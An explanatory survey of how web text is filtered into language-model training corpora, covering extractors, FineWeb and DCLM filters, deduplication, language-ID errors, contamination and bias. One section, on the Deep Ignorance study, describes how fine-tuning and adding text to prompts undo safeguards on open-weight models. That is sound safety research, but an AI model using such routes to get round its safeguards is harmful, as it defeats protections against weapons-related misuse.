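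The extractor mattered much more on a test about tables. Li and colleagues filled a fifth of the training data with pages that contained real data tables, then asked the models questions about tables from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A model trained on twice as much text but without those pages scored 1.1%. The gaps were smaller for programming. In one set-up, models given extra pages with code scored 25.0% with resiliparse, 24.0% with trafilatura and 21.4% with jusText, while a model without those pages scored 22.5%.

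### Language and surface rules

Suppose the developer uses trafilatura, as FineWeb did, and the extracted tide page has 21 lines, made up of the title, subheadings, paragraphs, table rows and cookie notice. FineWeb drops pages whose address is on a blocklist of adult sites. It then estimates each remaining page's language with fastText, a small, fast text classifier, and keeps the page if its English score is at least 0.65. A page of ordinary English paragraphs passes easily.

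The next rules concern the surface of the text. DeepMind's rules for the corpus it built for its Gopher model counted words, checked for common function words and measured repetition. The rules for C4, a corpus that Google made from a 2019 crawl, dropped any page that contained a curly bracket, the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum" or a word from a list of banned words. They also deleted lines about JavaScript or cookie policies, so the tide page loses its cookie notice and has 20 lines left.

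C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. This rule would remove the title, subheadings and table from the tide page and leave its eight paragraphs. Freeburg says the rule destroyed more of the corpus's structural markup than anything else did.

Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one by one, measuring the effect of each on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. The punctuation rule gave the biggest gain of any single rule but removed about 30% of all tokens. The other C4 rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%, so FineWeb adopted those instead.

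To find replacements, the team compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl. They computed more than 50 statistics for each, such as average line length, and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. This gave 16 candidate rules, and after training test models with each, they kept three.

| FineWeb drops a page if | Tide page | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation | 40% | 10.1% |
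| 10% or more of its characters are in repeated lines | 0% | 12.5% |
| 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 60% | under 4% |

The tide page passes all three. If the club had posted two weeks of tide times instead of one, 19 of its 27 lines (70%) would be short, and FineWeb would drop the whole page, even though the explanation would be the same.

The evidence for these exact limits is thin. The test models' average scores for the 16 candidate rules ranged only from 42.03 to 42.93. Together, the three chosen rules raised the score by about 1% and removed about 22% of the tokens.

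### Removing duplicates

FineWeb finds near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that compares pages without storing their full text. It passes every run of five words on a page through 112 hash functions, which turn text into numbers that look random, and keeps only the smallest number from each function. For each function, the chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals *s*, the fraction of their five-word runs that appear on both pages.

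The program then divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group:

*chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴*

| Overlap between two pages | 50% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match | 5% | 56% | 77% | 92% | 98.8% |

If another sailing club had copied the tide page with a few changes, and 80% of the five-word runs were the same, the program would have a 92% chance of detecting the copy. It keeps one page at random from each group of duplicates, so it may keep the copy instead of the original.

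Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 archives at once, working back from the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them did hardly better than models trained on data with duplicates. In the oldest archives, the method had removed up to 90% of the text, and what remained was worse than what it had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. This makes sense because a page that stayed online for years would also appear in newer archives, so the program would delete the older copy and leave the old archives with mainly pages that had soon vanished.

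FineWeb's team got better results by removing duplicates only within each archive. But a page that appears in 50 archives may then be in FineWeb 50 times, and the team's test could only partly measure the harm from this repetition. The test models trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, a sample of less than 2% that would contain few of those copies. Training on the whole dataset would include nearly all of them. Held reports that Marin's team instead removed duplicates across its entire collection.

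### Four ideas of a good page

Surface rules in effect select pages laid out like ordinary prose, so they cannot distinguish a clear explanation of tides from a dull advertisement written in complete sentences. Developers have tried several ways of scoring the writing itself.

An early method, used in the 2020 pipeline CCNet, compared pages with Wikipedia. CCNet scored each page with a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and kept the pages with low perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If the model gives each word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Perplexity is low for pages full of phrases that are common in Wikipedia and high for slang, lists and spam.

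A later method trains a classifier on examples of good and ordinary pages, and DCLM's version of this is simple enough to follow by hand. Its features are the words on a page and the pairs of neighbouring words. During training, the program learns a weight for each feature, positive if it is typical of the good examples and negative if it is typical of the others. It then averages the weights of all the features on a page and turns the average, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

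*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

If phrases such as "this happens because" give the tide page an average weight of 0.9, its score is 0.71. An online shop's page with an average of −1.2 scores 0.23. DCLM keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages, so whether 0.71 is enough depends on the other pages' scores.

Lowering the cut-off keeps more text but reduces its average score. If five pages score 0.95, 0.80, 0.62, 0.40 and 0.31, a cut-off of 0.6 keeps three of them with an average of 0.79, and a cut-off of 0.3 keeps all five with an average of 0.62. In DCLM's tests on 7-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues found that keeping the top 10%, 15% and 20% gave Core scores of 41.0, 39.8 and 38.7.

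The choice of good examples had a larger effect. The table compares four choices, each with a cut-off of 10%.

| Examples of good text | Core |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 |
| A mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

The best classifier favoured pages that read like answers to questions, which suits a test made largely of questions. The team drew the ordinary examples at random from web pages that had already passed rules about surface features.

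DCLM's classifier also outscored other methods on a smaller model, with 30.2 compared with 29.0 for perplexity, 28.6 for asking a language model whether each page was useful, and 27.5 for surface rules alone. Given the variation between runs, its lead over perplexity is uncertain, but its gain over surface rules is fairly secure. PageRank, which Common Crawl once used to choose pages, did not help here, as keeping the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank gave 26.1.

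FineWeb-Edu based its definition of good text on ratings from Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which scored 460,000 pages for their value in teaching schoolchildren. Following its instructions, the model awarded up to five points, one at a time, starting with a point for any basic information on an educational topic. The instructions focused on school-level knowledge because the model would otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

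Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the team trained a small model to predict its ratings. Running the small model on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU hours. The filter rounds each prediction to a whole number and keeps pages that get at least 3, so it keeps a page with a prediction of 2.6 and removes one with 2.4.

In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Both results are from 2024. Developers have since moved from having language models rate a sample of pages to having them do the cleaning.

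### Language models as curators

Most of the programs described so far either keep or drop a whole page, even if only one paragraph is bad. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the extractor and the surface rules with one small language model of 0.6 billion parameters, which can also change a page.

ReScraper receives all the visible text of a page, with each line numbered. It first lists the lines to remove, which are those outside the main content. On the tide page these would be the menu, the cookie notice and the footer. It then chooses one of four operations.

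- Keep leaves the remaining text as it is.
- Edit removes further lines, or a few words within a line.
- Delete discards the page.
- Rewrite replaces the text with a new version, for pages that are informative but badly written.

Except when it rewrites text, the model outputs only line numbers and the strings to delete, and an ordinary program carries out these instructions. This keeps the model's output short and leaves the remaining text in the original author's words. Pages of more than 29,696 tokens are too long for the model and are excluded.

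ReScraper is a model trained to imitate three others. The first found a page's main content, and the second, with 27 billion parameters, followed written rules to choose whether to keep, edit or delete the page. If the second model chose to delete a page but FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored it at least 1, the third model rewrote it.

To test the result, the team cleaned the same 18 million pages in several ways and trained models of three sizes on each version. The table gives the models' Core scores. UltraX is a model that edits text after extraction, and DataOrchestra is a system in which one model passes text to others for cleaning or rewriting.

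| Cleaning method | Tokens left | 0.4 billion parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 17.7 billion | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| C4 rules | 5.1 billion | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| FineWeb rules | 5.2 billion | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 7.0 billion | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| UltraX | 10.8 billion | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DataOrchestra | 13.6 billion | 14.6 | 25.6 | 30.7 |
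| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

Strict filtering can hurt performance when data is short. C4's rules left 5.1 billion tokens, so the largest model, which trained on 55.9 billion, repeated them about 11 times and did worse than a model trained on uncleaned text. A model of the same size repeated ReScraper's output about 7.5 times and still did best.

ReScraper beats the next-best method by about 1.2 points for the two larger models. That is only slightly more than the variation between runs that *Beyond a Single Extractor* measured in a similar set-up, but ReScraper came first at all three model sizes, which makes a real advantage more likely. The comparison shows that a small model can clean pages better than fixed rules. None of the rival methods used a trained quality classifier such as DCLM's, so it doesn't show whether ReScraper's output would beat DCLM's top 10% of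 a much larger crawl.

Yu and colleagues switched off each step in turn. Removing the first, which strips menus and other clutter, lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score the most, by 16.6%. Without deletion the score fell by 8.8%, without rewriting by 7.8%, and without editing by 2.4%.

In Liang's Generative Curation, the system behind Atlantic-CC, a language model reads a page's raw HTML together with a written specification of useful training data. It then either produces clean text or discards the page. A developer can change the filter by editing the specification, without collecting new training examples.

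Generative Curation got 1.3 times as many tokens as Nemotron-CC from the same Common Crawl pages, and 13.5 times as many as DCLM. The second figure is so high largely because DCLM filters strictly. Its final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, or 1.6%. If DCLM kept the same share of these pages, Generative Curation kept about a fifth.

More text would be no advantage if it were worse. Liang compared the models in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, that token costs log₂(1 ÷ *p*) bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The measure adds up these costs and divides by the length of the text:

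*bits per byte = total bits ÷ number of bytes in the text*

In plain English text, each letter or space takes up one byte. If a sentence has 40 bytes and 10 tokens, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, the model's loss is 3 bits per token, or 30 bits in total. That is 0.75 bits per byte, and lower is better. Perplexity measures the same thing per token, but dividing by bytes lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently.

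Models trained on the new data had up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte than models trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC data. In the example, a reduction of that size would bring the sentence down to about 0.65 bits per byte, raising the probability of each correct token from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 6. The models had 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters.

A large language model is too slow to read billions of pages, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a model with 26 million parameters and another with 68 million. In a cascade, the fastest model usually runs first and the slower ones handle only the pages it passes on.

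The cascade agrees with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. The significance of that figure depends on how many pages the large model discards. If it discarded 90%, a program that rejected every page would agree with it 90% of the time. The training results are stronger evidence of the cascade's quality. Training on the cascade's data lowered the best bits-per-byte figures by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger models, so some of its disagreements with the large model may have been improvements.

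### How far the test results carry

Almost all of these results come from small models, because researchers cannot afford to train a large one for every filter. Li and colleagues checked whether small models predict the results of larger ones by ranking ten filtering methods at several model sizes. The scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.956 with those of models with 6.9 billion, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A filter that does best in a small test will therefore probably do best at 6.9 billion parameters too.

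However, even the larger models in that check trained on only 138 billion tokens, while recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion. At that scale, a developer using only DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens would have to repeat them roughly 4 to 10 times. A strict filter can therefore look best in a small test, where good text is plentiful, and do worse in a large training run. This is the main reason the higher yields of the 2026 methods matter.

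The choice of benchmarks also limits the results. Penedo and colleagues picked tests on which small models beat random guessing and scored consistently from run to run. Such tests are sensible for measuring small differences, but they leave out anything small models cannot do, such as working with very long documents. The developers who tune the filters also choose the tests, and a weakness that no test covers goes unnoticed. Extractors, for example, seemed interchangeable until the tests included questions about tables.

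FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects school-level explanations, and the dataset's largest gains came on school-style questions. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted scientific papers better than one trained on FineWeb (perplexity of 10.2 against 12.2, where lower is better), but predicted Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8) and general web pages (18.3 against 14.5) worse. A developer who wanted a model to understand informal writing would have reason to prefer FineWeb, despite its lower exam scores.

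A filter can also raise a model's benchmark scores by selecting pages that contain the test questions. Nathan Godey and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that quality filters based on neural networks increase benchmark contamination in English and French data. The DCLM team checked their own dataset for this by removing text that matched questions and answers from MMLU and HellaSwag, then training again. Neither score fell, and MMLU rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions probably do not explain DCLM's results on those two tests.

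## What unwanted text gets past the filters?

A filter can keep unwanted text, which lowers its precision (the share of kept text that is wanted), or drop wanted text, which lowers its recall (the share of wanted text that is kept).

If a crawl contains 1,000 Welsh pages and a filter for Welsh keeps 900 of them along with 300 English ones, the filter's recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. Recall depends only on how the filter treats Welsh pages, but precision also depends on how many other pages the crawl contains, so it is much harder to predict from a laboratory test.

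### Rare languages and the base-rate problem

Developers usually test language identifiers on similar amounts of text in each language. Suppose an identifier recognises 95% of the pages in some minority language and wrongly accepts 0.1% of English pages. In a test on 1,000 pages of each, it would keep 950 correct pages and one English page.

Real crawls are far less balanced. In Nagel's counts for 2022, English made up 46.6% of Common Crawl's pages and Malayalam 0.021%. Malayalam is easy to recognise because it has its own script, so the table instead uses an invented language with the same share but written in the Latin alphabet, and another that is a hundred times rarer. In every row, the crawl has three billion pages and the program has the same error rates.

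| Text to sort | Correct pages kept | English pages kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 1,000 pages of each | 950 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Crawl with 630,000 pages in the language | 598,500 | 1,398,000 | 30% |
| Crawl with 6,300 pages in the language | 5,985 | 1,398,000 | 0.4% |

This is the base-rate problem. When the wanted text is rare, a tiny error rate on everything else produces more false matches than true ones. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula:

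*precision = x × r ÷ [x × r + (1 − x) × f]*

where *x* is the language's share of the crawl, *r* is the recall, and *f* is the share of all other pages that the program wrongly accepts.

A Google team trying to build a corpus of a thousand languages used a language identifier that covered 1,629. In tests, the median language had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.9%. But on web text, human judges found that only about 5% of the identifier's output was correct for many of the rarer languages.

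The mistakes were systematic and differed by language. Half of the Oromo corpus consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo. Much of the Chechen corpus was Russian with a space between every letter. People also decorate English words with Cherokee characters, so even a script that belongs to one language does not guarantee a clean corpus.

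Caswell and colleagues proposed both keeping only sentences that contained words typical of the language and using a more powerful neural identifier. Median precision rose from 5.5% to 71.2%.

### An audit of 205 corpora

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined 205 language-specific corpora from five public collections to see how widespread such errors were. OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary text from Common Crawl. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain sentence pairs meant to be translations of each other, so a pair can also be wrongly translated.

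The team took a random sample of 100 lines from each corpus, or all of them if there were fewer. Fifty-one volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages well, marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, in collections of paired translations, mistranslated. For languages none of them spoke, the volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. The instructions asked them to be lenient, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality.

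| Collection | Corpora audited | Correct, all languages counted equally | Correct, weighted by corpus size | Corpora under 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was. The weighted column helps explain why nobody had reported this earlier. English alone supplies 36% of mC4's sentences, so a person reading random sentences from the whole collection would rarely see a bad one.

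The team deliberately focused on the smallest corpora, so these proportions do not apply to all languages. An estimate near 50% based on 100 lines also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Such an estimate is too imprecise to rank similar corpora, but it can identify one with almost no usable text.

Some entire corpora had the wrong language label. Kreutzer and colleagues counted 83 corpora with incorrect or non-standard language codes, 70 of them in JW300, a collection they checked only for labels. In JW300, 48 corpora were labelled as sign languages but contained text in languages such as English and Spanish. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana.

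Running a better language identifier over the finished data only partly solved the problem. On the noisiest CCAligned corpora, it raised median precision from 13.8% to 43.9% but reduced recall by 77.5%. It raised the share of correct sentences in the Lingala corpus from 8% to 80% but removed half of the correct sentences, a serious loss for a language with so little text.

### What newer multilingual corpora still contain

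FineWeb2 applies the FineWeb recipe to languages other than English, using 96 Common Crawl archives. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, gave each language its own cut-off for the identifier's confidence score:

*cut-off = median score − one standard deviation*

The cut-off can't go below 0.3 or above 0.9. A language with a median of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would have a cut-off of 0.7.

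The team then estimated contamination by counting documents that contained none of the words typical of their supposed language. Such documents made up more than 10% of the text collections for about a third of some 1,900 languages, and the team removed most of them from those collections. A manual check of three smaller languages found that precision improved by almost 30% in some cases.

Text in the right language can still be a poor sample of it. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 1,320 of them (about 70%), more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on the text for one of these pairs would learn mostly from scripture and encyclopedia entries, with little everyday language.

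*HPLT 3.0* (2025), which documents another large multilingual collection, describes repeated human inspection and pipeline corrections over several releases. Removing boilerplate and identifying languages remained difficult. The project publishes samples and statistics for each language so that users can look for problems themselves.

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave a language-model agent (a program that can plan and use tools) read-only access to FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents and asked it to find systematic faults. The agent wrote a rule to pick out each group of suspicious documents. A native speaker then judged samples from these groups, mixed with random documents, without knowing which was which.

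| Group found by the agent | Share of Slovak documents | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm | 5.32% | 74% of 19 |
| Adult spam, three rules | 0.20% to 0.39% each | 83% to 100% |
| Suspected machine translations | 0.28% | 7% of 14 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 81% of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 53% of 17 |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 8% of 25 |

The speaker's labels supported every group except the suspected translations, which were no worse than random documents. The content farm consisted of 1.4 million machine-generated pages on free hosting services. Its pages were long, so it supplied 12.3% of the words in the Slovak corpus. In one archive from early 2023, it made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents.

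The farm passed the filters because its pages had none of the faults the filters look for. Their average language score was 0.98, and the text differed enough from page to page that duplicate removal found no matches. Stricter settings would have increased the farm's share of the documents, since they would have kept 86.6% of its documents but only 52.0% of the rest.

The researchers found most of the same problems more cheaply by showing the same model 300 documents with low language scores. It produced four rules that the speaker's labels supported, at a cost of $1.03, while each agent run produced two or three and cost more than $2. Even a random draw of 300 documents would contain about 16 from the farm. However, only the agent measured how common each problem was across the whole corpus. Neither method shows how much bad text remains undiscovered.

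### Searching a whole corpus

Reading a sample of a corpus reveals common faults but is likely to miss a leaked test question or a private phone number, which may occur once in a billion documents. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools to count and search every document in ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. The search tool uses an index that lists which documents contain each word. The counting tool goes through the whole corpus. To find duplicates without holding all the text in memory, it converts each document into a short code and counts how often each code occurs.

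About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open copy of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were exact duplicates of others. OSCAR contained 1.8 million copies of one message telling visitors to register before logging in. C4 had no exact duplicates, but unusually many of its documents had certain lengths. Some of these were pages that a program had generated from one template, such as one site's separate pages for every phone number.

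The team searched for personal data using patterns that match the typical form of an email address, phone number or IP address, and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. The English part of mC4 had the most, with an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. Of the matches checked there, 92% of the apparent email addresses were real, but only 66% of the apparent phone numbers were. In a collection of image captions, just 7% of the apparent phone numbers were real, because many other strings of digits look the same.

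FineWeb2 masks email and public IP addresses. In the Slovak sample, 3.74% of documents contained a placeholder for removed text, and only 0.009% still contained an email address. Names and phone numbers may remain, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on FineWeb2.

Elazar and colleagues also searched four of the corpora for questions from 82 test sets. They counted a test example as leaked if all parts of its question appeared in one document. For 15 of the test sets, at least 5% of the examples had leaked into one or more corpora. RedPajama contained every example from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an earlier audit of C4, used a similar search for exact matches. Such searches miss reworded questions and count documents that contain a question but not its answer.

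### How quality filters concentrate test questions

A quality classifier can make such leaks worse. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 test items among 99,965 ordinary FineWeb documents. The items came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (very hard science questions), and each was a separate document containing the question and its solution. The researchers then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

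The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. A test question with a worked solution looks much like the answered instructions and Reddit explanations it was given as examples of good text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which selects for teaching material, also ranked test items highly. The team's own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity and grammar, did not noticeably raise their ranking.

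Suppose 10 million documents include 100 leaked test items, or one in 100,000. If a developer keeps the top 5% and all 100 items are among the 500,000 documents left, the share rises to one in 5,000. For the same number of training tokens, each item will then appear about 20 times as often as it would without filtering. With DCLM's usual cut-off of 10%, the factor is 10.

Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 1% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 1, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and for 24% in the data of its successor, OLMo 2, which used DCLM's classifier. Other parts of the training data also changed, so the classifier may account for only part of the rise. Some matches are meaningless, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

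The effect of these leaks on scores is less clear. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but every other model in the comparison also scored higher on them, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. Questions widely available online may be easier, or all the developers may have collected the same leaks.

The team also deliberately contaminated a model with benchmark data in the last stage of training. The benchmark data had to make up 16% of that stage's mix for the model to match the average score of Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B. A few stray pages among trillions of tokens would presumably have far less effect, although leaks that occur early and repeatedly in training may have a stronger effect than data added this late.

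Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement from quality filters. The DCLM team found that scores on two tests held up after it removed matching text. But a comparison between filtered and unfiltered data is fair only if the developer has searched both for the test questions, and exact searches miss copies with different formatting. Godey and colleagues decided not to clean their own data, partly because they would be comparing their models with rivals whose data had not been cleaned.

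### Text written by language models

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 archives going back to January 2019, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by about 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

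| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central | 27.5% |

These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model polished, so they do not measure worthless text. They also describe the raw archive, and nobody has shown whether later filtering raises or lowers the share.

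The estimates rely on imperfect detectors. The main one, an open model from the company Pangram, caught 72% of AI text in one English benchmark but only 36% in a benchmark of other languages. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran it on archives from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. It still flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They corrected the totals for both kinds of error:

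*true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

If the detector flags 27% of English pages, the true share is (27 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or about 33%. The full statistical model follows the same logic but adds separate error rates for different groups of pages and a second detector for English.

A developer can correct a total in this way, but not the classification of a single page. In the example, deleting every flagged page would still leave about 13% AI text in the corpus, since the detector misses 28% of it. At the same error rates, about half of the flagged pages would be human writing on sites where only 6% of pages contain AI text, because of the base-rate problem. For other languages, the detector would miss nearly two thirds of the AI text.

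Pangram's commercial model detects AI text better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71% of the non-English AI text, but it charges by the word, so the researchers used it only for checks. Corpora such as FineWeb2, whose archives end in April 2024, include relatively little AI text, but developers who want newer pages have to accept more of it.

### Removing a dangerous subject on purpose

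Developers can also try to remove texts on a particular subject so that a model never learns it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can undo its safety training by training it further (fine-tuning). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing certain biology texts before training would have a more lasting effect than safety training.

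Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from specialist biology papers. In the second, a small classifier processed the flagged documents and cleared the harmless ones. Most documents contained at most one listed term, so the classifier had little text to process, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

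The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list flagged, which removed 8.42% of the main training documents. The team accepted low precision here to raise recall. In the data for the last 50 billion tokens, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the word list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore classed nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

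On general tests that excluded biology, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one. On questions about biology related to weapons, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better in the ordinary multiple-choice format, where a model can use clues in the wording. Choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test.

The effect lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, the test measures background knowledge as a proxy for dangerous skills, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

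Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. When a prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer, the filtered models answered well, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it had not learned. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the abstracts this way. But no model, even with both safeguards, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and put the relevant text in the prompt.

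## What useful text do the filters throw away?

A researcher has to compare the text before and after filtering to find good pages that a filter dropped, because the finished corpus doesn't contain them. Bad pages that the filter kept are still in the corpus, where anyone can find them. The corpus also lacks the text that no crawler ever reached.

### What C4's banned-word list removed

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues prepared and compared three versions of Google's C4 corpus for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

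| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the banned-word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

Some sources of the final version were unexpected. Google's patent search supplied more tokens than any other site. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of these texts were machine translations. Software had converted some older patents from scans to text, leaving misspellings and missing words. Wikipedia, large newspapers and open-access science publishers also ranked near the top. US military sites contributed 33.9 million tokens, about 0.02% of the corpus.

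In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% came from servers in the United States. Servers in India hosted 3.4% as many pages as those in the US, and servers in Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location only roughly indicates where a page was written, since a Nigerian business may rent space on an American server.

The banned-word list began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. C4 dropped every document that contained any word on the list, which removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were about three times as long as those that stayed (roughly 1,400 tokens against 430). Such a rule is more likely to remove long documents. If a listed word appeared at random once in every 20,000 words on average, the rule would drop 2% of 400-word pages and 98% of 80,000-word books.

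Dodge's team sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Among words for identities, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. The team read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of that small sample was therefore text the list was meant to remove, but the rest included discussions of same-sex marriage.

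To estimate whose English the list removed, the researchers used a program that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data which words are typical of different groups.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents the list removed | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

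The list contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, which may account for part of the gap. The program was trained on tweets, so its labels for long web pages are uncertain. Based on these figures, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus even without the list, so the crawl, C4's other rules and the program's errors must account for the rest of the scarcity.

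The list also affected how models split words into pieces. The first model trained on C4 used a vocabulary that Google derived from the cleaned text, and this vocabulary splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues recommended against banned-word lists, but developers have since found less drastic ways to use them. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* passed flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared many of them. For its 2026 model Beam, the AI company Reflection made blocked terms one of several dozen signals available to its filtering rules.

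### Whose writing counts as good?

Quality classifiers replaced many such lists, but they may also discard useful text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit from random web pages. They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The writers were all students working in a similar format, and the researchers could use each school's location to find census data about its neighbourhood.

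Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. The researchers separated these influences with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wholly urban county, compared with wholly rural | +6.9 |
| 40 points more adults with degrees | +2.4 |
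| Home values eight times as high | +3.0 |
| Four times as many students | +1.2 |

A school with all four advantages would score about 13 points higher. The factors in the model together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a larger effect on single articles. In a sample of opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9.

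The researchers also checked the scores against three human standards of quality.

- **Accuracy.** Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had the same distribution of scores.
- **Exam marks.** In 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners, the score barely followed the examiners' marks (a correlation of 0.12). The essay question mattered far more, and answers about advertising scored 67 points higher than answers to the question used as a baseline.
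- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

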